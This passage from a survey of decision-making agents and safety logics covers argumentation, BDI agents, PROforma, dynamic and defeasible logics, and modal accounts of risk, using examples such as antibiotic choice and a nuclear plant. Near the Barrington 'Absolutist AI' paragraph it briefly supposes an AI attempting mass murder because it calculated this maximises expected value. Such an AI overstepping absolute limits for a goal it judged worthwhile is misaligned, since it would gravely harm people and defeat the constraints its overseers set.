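| Gentamicin | w2: kidney damage | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| Other antibiotic | w3: neither hazard | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Other antibiotic | w4: uncontrolled infection | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Wait | w5: uncontrolled infection | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The expected losses are 6 for gentamicin, 5 for the other antibiotic and 100 for waiting, so the agent should give the other antibiotic. If an uncontrolled infection has a loss of 130 instead of 100, the expected loss rises to 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 for the other antibiotic and to 130 for waiting, so gentamicin becomes the best choice.

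The choice switches when the loss from an uncontrolled infection is 120, because 0.05 × 120 = 6, the expected loss with gentamicin. An uncontrolled infection after the other antibiotic is half as likely as kidney damage after gentamicin, so the other antibiotic is better as long as the infection is less than twice as bad. With the original losses, the choice also switches if the chance of an uncontrolled infection is 7% instead of 5%, and few clinics could distinguish these two rates using their own records.

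Counting the arguments about the two hazards would leave even waiting tied with the drugs, because each option has one argument for it and one against.

### Arguments with degrees of support

Das wanted to keep the domino model's arguments but give them numerical strengths. In *Logic of Probabilistic Arguments*, the formula ⟨sup_d⟩F means that F has support of degree d, a number between 0 and 1. In the ball-game example, transport disruption supports "cancelled" to degree 0.7, and the host club's poor finances support "not cancelled" to degree 0.6.

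The model has accessibility relations for belief and for goals, and a support relation that links a world w and a degree d to sets of worlds. ⟨sup_d⟩F is true at w if F holds throughout at least one set linked to w with degree d. Belief is more demanding, because F must hold at every world accessible by the belief relation. Das uses one possible world for each candidate, such as *on*, *cancelled* and *postponed*. This suits questions about what is true, but the treatment agent needs at least two worlds for gentamicin to distinguish the outcome with kidney damage from the outcome without it.

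Read literally, the logic's axioms prevent an agent from having an argument on each side of a question. Under one axiom, if F has support d1 and G has support d2, then "F and G" has a support calculated from both. Applied to the two arguments about cancellation, this axiom gives some support to "cancelled and not cancelled", but under another axiom, contradictions have no support. Das's conditions on the models avoid this conflict by combining two sets of worlds only if the sets overlap. The first axiom needs the same restriction.

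The axiom also does not explain how several arguments for one conclusion strengthen each other. If the combined support is the product of the two degrees, two arguments of strength 0.7 yield 0.49, less than either provides alone. Das therefore combines arguments outside the logic, in a Bayesian belief network, a graph of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. A program converts each argument into a fragment of the network and fills any gaps in the tables with equal probabilities. For example, the argument from transport disruption does not cover the case where transport runs normally, so the program enters 0.5 for that case.

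Before any evidence arrives, Das's network gives a 0.32 probability that the game will be cancelled. Evidence of transport disruption and rain raises this to 0.37, the same as for postponement. News that no other slot is free then raises cancellation to 0.38 and lowers postponement to 0.34. Das says that such rankings are guaranteed to be consistent with probability theory. The probabilities can still be inaccurate, however, and many of them come from entries that nobody estimated. The network also assigns a probability of two-thirds to an option with two arguments for it and one against. This is the proportion rule of the early 1990s, and it has the same weakness.

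*Symbolic argumentation for decision making under uncertainty* (Das, 2005) instead uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of support for a claim from evidence against it by assigning weight to sets of worlds as well as to single worlds. Transport disruption would place 0.7 on the world where the game is cancelled and leave the other 0.3 on the set of all three worlds, so the 0.3 would not count as evidence that the game is on. Two independent arguments of strength 0.7 for cancellation then combine to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. For a drug with little safety data, the same method can leave most of the weight uncommitted, whereas a default of 0.5 would look like an estimate of the risk.

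Das (2008), in *Foundations of decision-making agents*, combined these lines of work in a model called P3. The book represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements, as probabilities, and as possible worlds. It gives a domino model for P3, formalises P3 in a modal "logic of agents' beliefs", and combines arguments using either Dempster–Shafer theory or belief networks. According to the publisher's description, the resulting method has several advantages over expected utility theory.

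Support alone is not enough to choose a treatment, because it does not separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it is. If the loss from infection rises from 100 to 130, no probability changes, so someone would have to adjust the support for each drug by hand. A chapter of the 2008 book covers influence diagrams, which can represent this change directly because they add decisions and utilities to a belief network.

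### Worlds as trees of futures

Other researchers came to possible worlds from decision theory. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) models agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, desires are its objectives, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Each possible world in the model is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent.

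Rao and Georgeff start from an ordinary decision tree, which contains the agent's choices and chance events in the environment. They remove each chance event by making one copy of the tree for each possible outcome. Each resulting tree contains only choices and has a probability. In the treatment example, suppose that two independent facts are uncertain: whether gentamicin would damage this patient's kidneys, and whether the infection resists the other antibiotic. This gives four worlds, each with three branches. The last three columns show the loss at the end of each branch.

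| World | Weight | Gentamicin | Other antibiotic | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys tolerate gentamicin, infection not resistant | 0.855 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Kidneys vulnerable, infection not resistant | 0.095 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Kidneys tolerate gentamicin, infection resistant | 0.045 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Kidneys vulnerable, infection resistant | 0.005 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The belief relation represents the probabilities, and the desire relation represents the payoffs. A "deliberation function" then picks the best branch, and only that branch remains in the worlds accessible by the intention relation. The expected losses are again 6, 5 and 100, so minimising expected loss selects the other antibiotic. Rao and Georgeff also mention maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin selects gentamicin, whose worst loss is 60, compared with 100 for each of the others.

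The four worlds also give the value of a quick laboratory test for resistance. The agent would give the other antibiotic if the result were negative, with a loss of 0, and gentamicin if it were positive, with an expected loss of 6. Since 5% of results would be positive, the test would reduce the expected loss from 5 to 0.3. Under Fox and colleagues' rule for commitment, the agent should not commit yet if such a test is cheap and treatment can wait for the result.

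When good estimates are unavailable, Rao and Georgeff drop the numbers, so that the agent either believes, desires or intends a proposition or does not. They then ask how belief, desire and intention should constrain one another. In Das's logic, every goal world is also a belief world, so whatever the agent believes becomes one of its goals. An agent that believes cisplatin will damage the patient's kidneys would have kidney damage as a goal, and nobody could tell from a record of its goals whether it aimed at the harm or accepted it as a side effect. Rao and Georgeff avoid this in one version of their logic by requiring only that the sets of belief, desire and intention worlds overlap.

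Rao and Georgeff also study when an agent should give up a plan. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops plans accordingly, and an "open-minded" one also drops plans when its desires change. They applied these ideas in an air-traffic system called OASIS, unrelated to the cancer program. The air-traffic system was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data and ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft.

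The OASIS agent that planned the order of landings was single-minded, meaning that it kept to a sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Classical decision theory would call for a new calculation after every change in the wind, but the wind might change again before the agent finished. The agent's rule saves time, but it refers only to arrival times. This rule alone would not make the agent reconsider because of a hazard that left the schedule intact, so a designer would need to add a safety condition or leave the hazard to another agent.

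While running, OASIS agents stored beliefs only about the present and chose from plans written in advance. They did not compute with the full set of possible worlds, because proving theorems in the logic could take unlimited time. Rao and Georgeff used the worlds to specify the agents and to check their behaviour beforehand.

### PROforma and its evaluations

PROforma is a similar compromise. A PROforma program consists of four kinds of task: actions, enquiries that collect data, decisions, and plans that contain other tasks. A decision lists candidates with arguments for and against them. A designer can have the program either commit to a candidate automatically or only recommend it to a clinician. Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that PROforma had no specific support for monitoring, although programmers could build it from other features.

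In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) tested the language by building a system for patients with high blood pressure. Pharmacists would measure a patient's blood pressure and enter it on a website. The system would then advise when the patient should return, whether a doctor should change the medication, and whether the case was urgent. The team planned to use it in six pharmacies and invite 250 patients.

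Sutton and colleagues judged PROforma by whether it could express the necessary distinctions and draw the right conclusions, whether people could read and write it easily, and whether it helped the system explain its advice. They found it adequate for the clinical reasoning but less convenient for discussions with medical experts, so the team drew its models in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, and then translated them into PROforma. These are the developers' own observations from one project, and Sutton had helped write the language's specification. The evaluation did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

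In *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020) tested how quickly a team could turn new medical guidance into a program. They built a PROforma model of the BMJ's March 2020 advice on COVID-19 in about three weeks. It had 46 data definitions, ten clinical situations and eight main decisions, and its rules raised "red flags" for hazardous situations. The team provided test cases but described the model as incomplete and not ready for clinical use. A company founded by Fox built a separate PROforma application for a hospital emergency department in Liverpool, where connecting it to the hospital's computers was much harder than writing the medical model.

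The 2013 paper also lists routine uses of PROforma, including the British health service's NHS Direct triage service, but gives no results for them. Neither the blood-pressure project nor the COVID-19 project tests the possible-worlds semantics. Sutton and colleagues describe the semantics of PROforma as defining the value of each expression and how the state of a process changes after each operation. The program that runs a PROforma model records one current state, not a set of alternative worlds. A mistake in the modal logic in *Safe and Sound* would therefore not have changed the results of the evaluations. Testing that logic would require comparing its classification of actions as safe or unsafe with expert judgement or patient outcomes.

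### Whether an agent needs the numbers

Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, accepted that numerical methods have strong theoretical foundations, but called them "representationally weak". Fox also complained that expected utility theory covers only part of a decision. He and his colleagues later supported this by quoting the statistician Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of the theory, who admitted that it "can give no scientific advice" on when a decision is needed or what is relevant to framing it. They also cited the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced firefighters and other experts did not estimate probabilities and utilities, or even compare options side by side. However, Klein's finding describes how experts decide and does not show whether they would do better with numbers.

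Decision theorists reply that whatever an agent does, including nothing, involves risk. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* makes this argument and adds that an agent that ignores probabilities will eventually lose to one that takes them into account. The second claim applies only over many decisions made with reasonably accurate probabilities, such as those of a hospital that treats thousands of infections. For a drug with few recorded cases, the probabilities may be little better than guesses, and calculating with them does not make them more accurate.

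The reply is still strong against simple counting. Counting arguments weighs them all equally, which is almost certainly wrong when one concerns a price and another a fatal reaction. But Fox's framework does not require counting. Fox and colleagues include expected utility among the methods for combining an agent's reasons, and the COVID-19 team allowed numerical weights where data existed. Fox's objection did not go as far as that of some philosophers, who deny that risk is a matter of probability at all.

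Some methods need less than full probabilities and utilities. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes* (2021) describes decision criteria for agents that can rank outcomes but cannot put numbers on them. In the treatment example, a ranking is enough to rule out waiting. The other antibiotic does better than waiting in two of the four worlds and equally well in the other two, so waiting cannot be the best choice, whatever the weights, unless the infection is certain to be resistant. Gentamicin does better than waiting in all four worlds as long as kidney damage is less bad than an uncontrolled infection. Neither drug does better than the other in every world, so the choice between them depends on numbers, but the agent does not need an exact loss for each hazard. With the weights in the table, it only has to judge whether an uncontrolled infection is more than twice as bad as kidney damage.

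## Absolutely safe and normally safe actions, 1998 to 2013

The agents of the 1990s could treat a hazard as one argument among several or as a condition on commitment, but neither method defined a safe action. The [SAFE] operator of OaSiS didn't define one either. *Safety Logics* (Bell and Huang, 1998) developed a possible-worlds semantics for safety. According to the bibliography page *Zhisheng Huang* (1996), Huang worked at Queen Mary and Westfield College, where researchers had studied general safety concepts for the RED project, and presented a paper on absolute safety at Stanford in January 1996. A second part, *Safety Logics II* (Bell and Huang, 1996), followed in August at the European AI conference in Budapest. The 1998 chapter appeared in Hunter and Parsons's *Applications of Uncertainty Formalisms*, which grew out of a workshop at the same conference.

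The logician Alan Ross Anderson had developed an earlier logic of safety. In 1967 he used a constant V, for "the bad thing", to define obligation and prohibition. A year later he called a statement p safe if p guarantees that V is false. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, points out an awkward consequence of this definition. "p and q" guarantees everything that p guarantees, so if it is safe that John drinks a glass of water, it is also safe that he drinks a glass of water and detonates a bomb.

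Lokhorst proposes instead that p is safe if it does not guarantee the bad thing. This definition excludes the bomb but would allow Russian roulette, since pulling the trigger does not guarantee a death. Lokhorst does not expect such a simple language to capture the concept fully, noting that the Oxford English Dictionary lists eleven senses of "safety".

Dynamic logic avoids the bomb problem by attaching safety to actions, each with its own arrows. Drinking water and drinking water while detonating a bomb are different actions with different outcomes, so the safety of one doesn't imply the safety of the other. This fails if the modeller defines the joint action as the overlap between the arrows for drinking and the arrows for detonating, because every outcome of the joint action is then an outcome of drinking alone.

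### Actions built from other actions

Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic in 1976 for reasoning about computer programs. Its precursor was Tony Hoare's notation {P} C {Q}, called a Hoare triple, which means that if program C starts when P is true and finishes, Q is true at the end. Dynamic logic expresses this as P → [C]Q. Unlike a Hoare triple, [C]Q is a formula, so it can appear inside other formulas. *The Gamut of Dynamic Logics* (van Eijck and Stokhof, 2005) applies the same kind of model to opening a window and sending an email.

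*The Many Uses of Dynamic Logic* (Ahrendt, Beckert and colleagues) gives four ways to build complex actions, each with a rule that reduces claims about the complex action to claims about its parts.

| Action | Meaning | Arrows from w to v | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a;b | do a, then b | an a-arrow from w to some u, and a b-arrow from u to v | [a;b]p ↔ [a][b]p |
| a ∪ b | do a or b | an a-arrow or a b-arrow from w to v | [a ∪ b]p ↔ [a]p ∧ [b]p |
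| a* | do a any finite number of times, or not at all | a chain of zero or more a-arrows | [a*]p ↔ p ∧ [a][a*]p |
| ?q | go on only if q is true | an arrow from w to itself if q is true there, otherwise none | [?q]p ↔ (q → p) |

Tests make it possible to write ordinary programs. "If q then a, else b" is (?q;a) ∪ (?¬q;b). At any world one of the two tests fails, so only the other branch can run. "While q, do a" is (?q;a)*;?¬q. The star allows any number of repetitions, but the last test fails if the program stops while q is still true, and the test inside the loop fails if the program tries to continue once q is false.

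Unlike the first OaSiS rules, this language can express the order of actions. The arrows for taxol followed by cisplatin differ from those for cisplatin followed by taxol, so [taxol;cisplatin]¬h can be true where [cisplatin;taxol]¬h is false.

### Absolute safety

Bell and Huang start with absolute safety, which they formalise by extending dynamic logic. In standard dynamic logic, the natural reconstruction is that an action a is absolutely safe at w if and only if [a]¬h is true at w, so no possible outcome of a contains the hazard h. Their extended logic may impose further conditions, but this formula is enough to derive how safety behaves in complex actions.

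By the rule for choice, a ∪ b is absolutely safe exactly when both a and b are. This is the right test if chance or another person decides between them. An agent that makes the choice itself needs only one safe option, so it should test a and b separately.

The sequence a;b is absolutely safe only if b is absolutely safe at every outcome of a, because [a;b]¬h is equivalent to [a][b]¬h. Two actions that are each safe now may therefore be unsafe in sequence. For example, someone can clean a sink safely with bleach or with an acidic descaler, but using one straight after the other can release chlorine gas. The sequence is absolutely safe whenever a is absolutely safe and b never leads from a world without the hazard to a world with it.

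Repetition raises the same difficulty many times over. A single dose of bleomycin may be safe although a long series damages the lungs, so [dose]¬h can be true at the start while [dose*]¬h is false. To prove that repetition is safe, one looks for a statement p that is true at the start and that the action always preserves. The induction principle of dynamic logic then gives [a*]p:

(p ∧ [a*](p → [a]p)) → [a*]p

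Van Eijck and Stokhof illustrate this reasoning with a vase of 35 white and 35 black pebbles. In each round someone draws two pebbles, then puts a black one in the vase if their colours match or returns the white one if they differ. The number of white pebbles either stays the same or falls by two, so it remains odd. The single pebble left after 69 rounds must therefore be white, which can be proved without examining the possible orders of drawing. For bleomycin, a suitable p is "the total dose is within the limit". Repeating the dose without a check does not preserve p, but (?q;dose)* does, where q means that the next dose would keep the total within the limit. If every world within the limit is free of lung damage, this guarded series is absolutely safe.

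### Hazards on the way and actions that cannot happen

The delivery robot from the three-world example shows a gap in the definition. Let s be the action of taking the next step. Starting from *kerb*, the robot may be blocking traffic at *road* after one step, but it is always at *door* after two. So [s;s]¬h is true at *kerb*, and the two-step plan counts as absolutely safe.

Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Semantics, Safety, & Dynamic Logic*, describes the distinction behind this result. An invariant must hold at every state of every course of events, whereas [a]p concerns only the final states of executions that finish. The remedy is to check each stage:

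- For a basic action, Safe(a) is [a]¬h.
- Safe(a;b) is Safe(a) ∧ [a]Safe(b).
- Safe(a ∪ b) is Safe(a) ∧ Safe(b).
- Safe(a*) is [a*]Safe(a).

Safe(s;s) is false at *kerb* because the first step may lead to *road*. But the remedy depends on how finely the modeller divides the actions. If crossing the road is a single basic action from *kerb* to *door*, the model has no intermediate world to check.

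The formula [a]¬h is also vacuously true when the agent cannot perform a, such as giving gentamicin when the hospital has run out of it. The definition therefore also needs the condition ⟨a⟩⊤, where ⊤ is any statement that is always true, which requires a to have at least one possible execution.

This condition is too weak for sequences. Suppose the robot's motor fails whenever it reaches *road*, so that no arrow leaves that world. The only complete execution of s;s goes from *kerb* to *door* and stays there. Both [s;s]¬h and ⟨s;s⟩⊤ are therefore true at *kerb*, even though the robot may end up stranded in traffic. As Ahrendt and colleagues explain, an execution that fails is excluded from the set of behaviours, however late it fails. The stronger condition ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]⟨b⟩⊤ requires b to be possible after every outcome of a. It is false at *kerb* when a and b are both s, because the first s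 may take the robot to *road*, where the second is impossible.

Programs that never finish also have to be checked stage by stage. An endless loop has no final worlds, so [a]¬h is vacuously true of a monitoring program that runs forever, and requiring ⟨a⟩⊤ would rule it out even if it works perfectly. Applying both conditions to each pass through the loop avoids both mistakes.

### From absolute to normal safety

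These repairs make absolute safety stricter, and it is already too strict for everyday purposes. A pedestrian crossing at a green light might be hit by a driver who has a stroke. If the model includes a world where this happens, crossing is not absolutely safe, and a sufficiently detailed model will include some such world for almost any action. The verdict then depends on which remote possibilities the modeller left out. Staying at home has hazardous outcomes too, so an agent that performs only absolutely safe actions may find none. The treatment agent is in this position because neither drug is absolutely safe, and waiting is not absolutely safe either.

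Bell and Huang therefore extend their analysis to normal safety and introduce a "defeasible dynamic logic" for it. A defeasible claim allows exceptions. Roughly, an action is normally safe if the hazard is absent from its most normal outcomes, even if it is present in others.

Bell and Huang also define a preferential entailment relation to represent common-sense reasoning about the normal termination of actions. In ordinary logic, premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every model of the premises, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In preferential entailment, the conclusion only has to be true in the most preferred models, which for their purpose would be those where actions end as normally as the premises allow. One can then conclude from "Ann crosses at the green light" that Ann arrives unhurt. If someone adds that a car has run the light, the preferred models change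 and the conclusion may no longer follow.

### Defeasible modalities

*Defeasible Modalities* (Britz and Varzinczak, 2013) develops a full logic of normal outcomes. Its operator can be used to define normal safety, although the paper did not set out to define safety. A preferential Kripke model adds a normality order ≺ to the worlds, arrows and valuation of an ordinary Kripke model, where u ≺ v means that u is more normal than v. No world is more normal than itself, the order is transitive, and it contains no infinite sequence of ever more normal worlds. Two worlds need not be comparable.

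The most normal outcomes of a at w are those a-outcomes for which no other a-outcome is more normal. Britz and Varzinczak call their new operators the "flag" and the "flame". Written as [a]ₙ and ⟨a⟩ₙ, with n for "normal", they have these truth conditions:

- [a]ₙp is true at w if and only if p is true at all the most normal outcomes of a at w.
- ⟨a⟩ₙp is true at w if and only if p is true at at least one of them.

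An action is normally safe when [a]ₙ¬h is true. Absolute safety implies normal safety, because [a]p → [a]ₙp holds in every such model. The ban on infinite sequences guarantees that any action with outcomes has most normal ones. Without the ban, an action whose outcomes became endlessly more normal would satisfy [a]ₙp for every p. An impossible action still does, so normal safety must also require ⟨a⟩⊤.

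Britz and Varzinczak explain the operator with a light switch. Someone toggles the switch in a dark room and the light stays off. The bulb may have blown beforehand, in which case the starting situation was abnormal, or toggling may have caused an overload, in which case the outcome was abnormal. Earlier logics could express that toggling always turns on the light in normal situations. The new operator applies at any starting world, normal or not, and ranks only the outcomes.

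Their proof procedure decides whether a formula is true in some model, using memory that grows at most with the cube of the formula's length. Entailment in this logic is monotonic, unlike in Bell and Huang's. If a knowledge base entails that an action is normally safe, adding premises never removes that conclusion, though the agent may learn that an abnormal outcome has occurred.

If a and b are each normally safe, so is the choice a ∪ b, but unlike with absolute safety, the converse fails. When the outcomes of b are all less normal than those of a, they don't affect whether a ∪ b is normally safe. The choice can then be normally safe even though b always leads to the hazard, so the agent has to test each option separately.

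### The nuclear power plant

Britz and Varzinczak's main example is a power station with an atomic pile and a cooling system. A surveillance agent has to detect hazardous situations so that a human controller can prevent a malfunction. The statement p means that the pile is on, c that the cooling is on, and h that the situation is hazardous. The situation is hazardous exactly when the pile is on without cooling. The action f flips the pile switch. The table orders the worlds from most to least normal, based on how the company runs the station. It usually keeps both systems on, sometimes stops the pile for maintenance, more rarely stops both, and runs the pile without cooling only in very exceptional situations.

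| World | Pile | Cooling | Outcomes of f | Most normal outcome | Is f safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | on | on | w2 | w2 | absolutely |
| w2 | off | on | w1 | w1 | absolutely |
| w3 | off | off | w1, w4 | w1 | normally |
| w4 (hazard) | on | off | w2, w4 | w2 | normally |

At w4 the agent faces a hazard. Flipping the switch normally removes it by stopping the pile, but the switch may fail and leave the plant at w4. The best argument for normal safety, the weaker notion, is that it allows the agent to try the switch, which a strict rule would forbid.

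In their example, Britz and Varzinczak also mistakenly cite w3 to show that flipping the switch when the pile is off normally, but not always, turns it on. The pile is on in both outcomes from w3. World w4 illustrates the distinction correctly, since flipping the switch there normally turns the pile off but may leave it running.

The result for w3 is more troubling. In w3 both systems are off, perhaps because the cooling needs maintenance, and someone starts the pile. One would expect the pile to run without cooling, which is the hazardous world w4. But because w1 is the most normal state of the plant overall, it becomes the normal outcome in the model, and the action counts as normally safe. A single order ranks worlds by how common they are in general, while the agent needs to know how expected they are after this action, from this world. Britz and Varzinczak mention an older logic by James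 Delgrande that selects normal worlds relative to the current one. A separate order for each starting world and action would solve the problem.

The agent also has a knowledge base of five formulas, which support weaker conclusions than the model does. They include the definition of h, p → [f]ₙ¬p (flipping the switch normally stops a running pile) and c → [f]ₙc (flipping it normally leaves the cooling on). Either result makes h false, so the agent can prove (p ∨ c) → [f]ₙ¬h, which covers w1, w2 and w4. For w3 it can prove only that at least one of the most normal outcomes is free of the hazard. The knowledge base allows models in which w1 and w4 are equally good candidates for the normal outcome, and in those models the flip is not normally safe.

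The model's second event, a malfunction m, can occur only at w4, and it either leads to w3 or leaves the plant at w4. Since w3 is the more normal outcome and contains no hazard, [m]ₙ¬h is true at w4, and the malfunction counts as normally safe. Britz and Varzinczak mention a possible meltdown, but no world in the model represents one. They intended the model to illustrate the semantics, not to describe a plant fully. A safety check on a real plant would need to include worlds that represent the dangerous outcomes of a malfunction.

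### The treatment agent and the abnormal outcome

In the treatment example, suppose gentamicin normally leads to w1 and the other antibiotic to w3, and that the patient has neither hazard in these outcomes. The exceptions are w2, where the patient has kidney damage, and w4, where the infection is uncontrolled. Waiting leads only to w5, so w5 is its most normal outcome, however unusual it may be in general.

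| Action | Absolutely safe? | Most normal outcome | Normally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin | no, because of w2 | w1 | yes |
| Other antibiotic | no, because of w4 | w3 | yes |
| Wait | no, because of w5 | w5 | no |

This test improves on a rule that forbids everything. It allows the agent to give either drug and forbids waiting, which is sensible when a patient has a treatable infection. But it does not help the agent choose between the drugs, because it does not depend on what happens at w2 or w4. If gentamicin killed the patient at w2 instead of damaging the kidneys, w1 would still be the normal outcome and gentamicin would still be normally safe.

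How often harm occurs likewise doesn't affect the test's result. With the invented weights used earlier, gentamicin damages the kidneys of one patient in ten. If 20 patients receive it and their outcomes are independent, the chance of kidney damage in at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But each treatment is normally safe, and [a]ₙp and [a]ₙq together imply [a]ₙ(p ∧ q). If the most normal outcome of treating all 20 is that each patient does well, the whole programme is also normally safe.

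Defining normality as probability would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a modeller splits w1 into ten worlds according to which nurse gives the drug, each with a weight of 0.09. The world with kidney damage, which has a weight of 0.1, then becomes the most probable, although nothing about the drug has changed. Some philosophers reply that normality is not meant to measure probability and that risk itself should be defined in terms of normality, a view called the normic account.

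A designer could use normal safety as a filter and then minimise expected loss among the actions that pass. With the original numbers, the filter removes waiting and the agent selects the other antibiotic, as it would have done by minimising expected loss alone. If the other antibiotic were unavailable and the loss at w2 were 2,000 instead of 60, gentamicin would have an expected loss of 200, against 100 for waiting. The agent would still give gentamicin, because the filter removes waiting.

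A more promising approach is to require absolute safety for the gravest hazards and normal safety for the rest. If g stands for a grave hazard, an action must satisfy [a]¬g ∧ [a]ₙ¬h. This selects the other antibiotic when kidney damage is the only grave hazard, and gentamicin when uncontrolled infection is the only one. If both are grave, or if the patient might die whatever the agent does, the agent again has no acceptable option.

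Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, similarly proposes training AI systems in general with absolute constraints that forbid certain acts however much value they might produce. An AI that attempts mass murder may have correctly calculated that this maximises expected value, but it is more likely to be severely misaligned. Barrington's constraints apply to acts, and a system can always refrain from attempting mass murder. A constraint on possible outcomes, such as [a]¬g, may be impossible to satisfy, so a designer who wants an absolute rule has good reason to apply it to acts where possible.

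Another repair adds levels to the normality order and requires worse hazards to be absent from more levels. Suppose w1 and w3 are at level 0, w2 is at level 1 and w4 is at level 2. Normal safety checks only level 0. A rule that also checks level 1 rejects gentamicin but accepts the other antibiotic. Someone has to decide how many levels to check for each hazard and compare the abnormal outcomes of different actions, a comparison the basic definition did not require. These judgements are less demanding than specifying exact probabilities and losses, but they serve much the same purpose.

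The agent can also ask whether it could recover from an abnormal outcome. Let h now mean that the patient has either hazard. The formula [a](h → ⟨b⟩ₙ¬h) requires that, wherever a leads to a hazard, some further action b has a normal outcome with neither hazard. Suppose doctors can still give gentamicin if the other antibiotic fails, but cannot reverse the kidney damage at w2. The other antibiotic then meets this condition, but gentamicin does not. Waiting also meets it, since gentamicin can follow, but waiting is not normally safe. Only the other antibiotic is both normally safe and recoverable. The agent can conclude this without probabilities, provided that gentamicin would not come too late at w4.

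## How close a hazard is and the debate over modal risk, 2009 to 2024

Normal safety ignores abnormal outcomes, and expected loss weights every outcome by its probability. Philosophers who study knowledge and risk have proposed instead counting the worlds that could easily have been actual. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argued that safety has a modal rather than probabilistic structure and modelled it with closeness between worlds. On this view, a person is safe from an event if it happens in no close world, and otherwise at risk of it.

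If wRv means that v is close to w, then "safe from h" is □¬h and "at risk of h" is ◇h. This definition gives safety the two properties Williamson says it has, closure and factiveness. Closure holds because if no close world contains h1 and none contains h2, then none contains "h1 or h2". Factiveness holds because every world is close to itself, which makes R reflexive, so □¬h implies ¬h. Someone who gets shot was therefore not safe from being shot. Low probability has neither property, because improbable events happen, and enough improbable hazards together can make it probable that one of them will occur.

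In *Risk*, Pritchard (2015) extended the idea to risk in general and argued that the probabilistic account cannot explain one kind of risk. On Pritchard's modal account, an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to happen.

### Equal odds, unequal closeness

Pritchard's main example compares two bombs hidden in a populated area. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) calls them Bomb 1 and Bomb 2. Bomb 1 explodes if six specific numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw, at odds of one in 14 million. Bomb 2 explodes only if three things happen: the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are again one in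 14 million.

Pritchard considers Bomb 1 clearly riskier, because a few balls falling differently would set it off, while a great deal would have to change for the three events to happen. Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, adds a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose "winner" dies a gruesome death. Adding tickets makes any given person's death less probable. But however many tickets there are, a slightly different draw would be enough to kill that person, so Pritchard considers everyone in the lottery to be at high risk.

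Pritchard also applies the account to a nuclear power station. Its safety system may be very unlikely to fail, but if it has no backup, a disaster is as close a possibility as a lottery win. A backup that starts when the first system fails makes a disaster both more distant and less probable.

### Three definitions and four verdicts

Ebert and colleagues set out a third account, the normic account, which replaces closeness with normality. They call an event abnormal if it needs a special explanation, as when a car doesn't start. A rare event isn't necessarily abnormal, because any particular set of lottery numbers is rare, but none needs more explanation than another.

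| Account | p is riskier than q when |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | p is more probable than q, given the evidence |
| Modal | the nearest world with p is closer to the actual world than the nearest world with q |
| Normic | the most normal world where p is true is more normal than any world where q is true, among the worlds that fit the evidence |

All three definitions compare events that are equally bad, leaving severity aside.

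To test the accounts, Ebert and colleagues add Bomb 3, which explodes if six specific numbers between 1 and 99 come up. There are about 1.1 billion possible draws, so Bomb 3 is 80 times less likely to explode than Bomb 1. The last row of the table covers a case in which Bomb 2's three events are going to happen but nobody knows this.

| Case | Probability of explosion | Closest explosion | Most normal explosion |
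|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb 1 | 1 in 14 million | very close | entirely normal |
| Bomb 2 | 1 in 14 million | distant | very abnormal |
| Bomb 3 | 1 in 1.1 billion | very close | entirely normal |
| Bomb 2, events going to happen | 1 in 14 million | the actual world | very abnormal |

On the probabilistic account, Bombs 1 and 2 are equally risky and Bomb 3 is much less so. On the modal and normic accounts, Bombs 1 and 3 are equally risky and Bomb 2 is less so. These last two accounts differ in the last row, where Bomb 2 explodes. Its modal risk is then at the maximum, because the explosion is part of the actual world, but its normic risk stays low because the evidence and the normality of the events have not changed.

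Ebert and colleagues doubt that Bomb 3 is as risky as Bomb 1, so they do not defend the normic account as a complete account of risk. They favour pluralism, the view that the probabilistic and normic accounts each make precise one aspect of the ordinary notion of risk. They also question how much the original comparison between Bombs 1 and 2 proves. In their survey of 105 people, more preferred to face Bomb 2 than Bomb 1, but a majority judged the two equally risky, and only about one in three judged Bomb 1 riskier.

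People who judged Bomb 1 riskier may not have believed the stipulated odds. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in Bomb 2. If the three events in Bomb 2 are independent and each has similar odds, the chance of an explosion is about one in 125 billion, which makes Bomb 1 riskier on the probabilistic account too.

### Whether small risks add up

Suppose a driver will be late for a meeting only if the car breaks down or there is a traffic jam. The risk of each is low, so the driver concludes that the risk of being late is low. Ebert and colleagues call this "checklist reasoning". It is valid on the modal and normic accounts. Every world where "p or q" is true is a world where p is true or q is true, so the closest or most normal of these worlds is also the closest or most normal world for at least one of p and q. The risk of "p or q" therefore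 equals the higher of the two risks.

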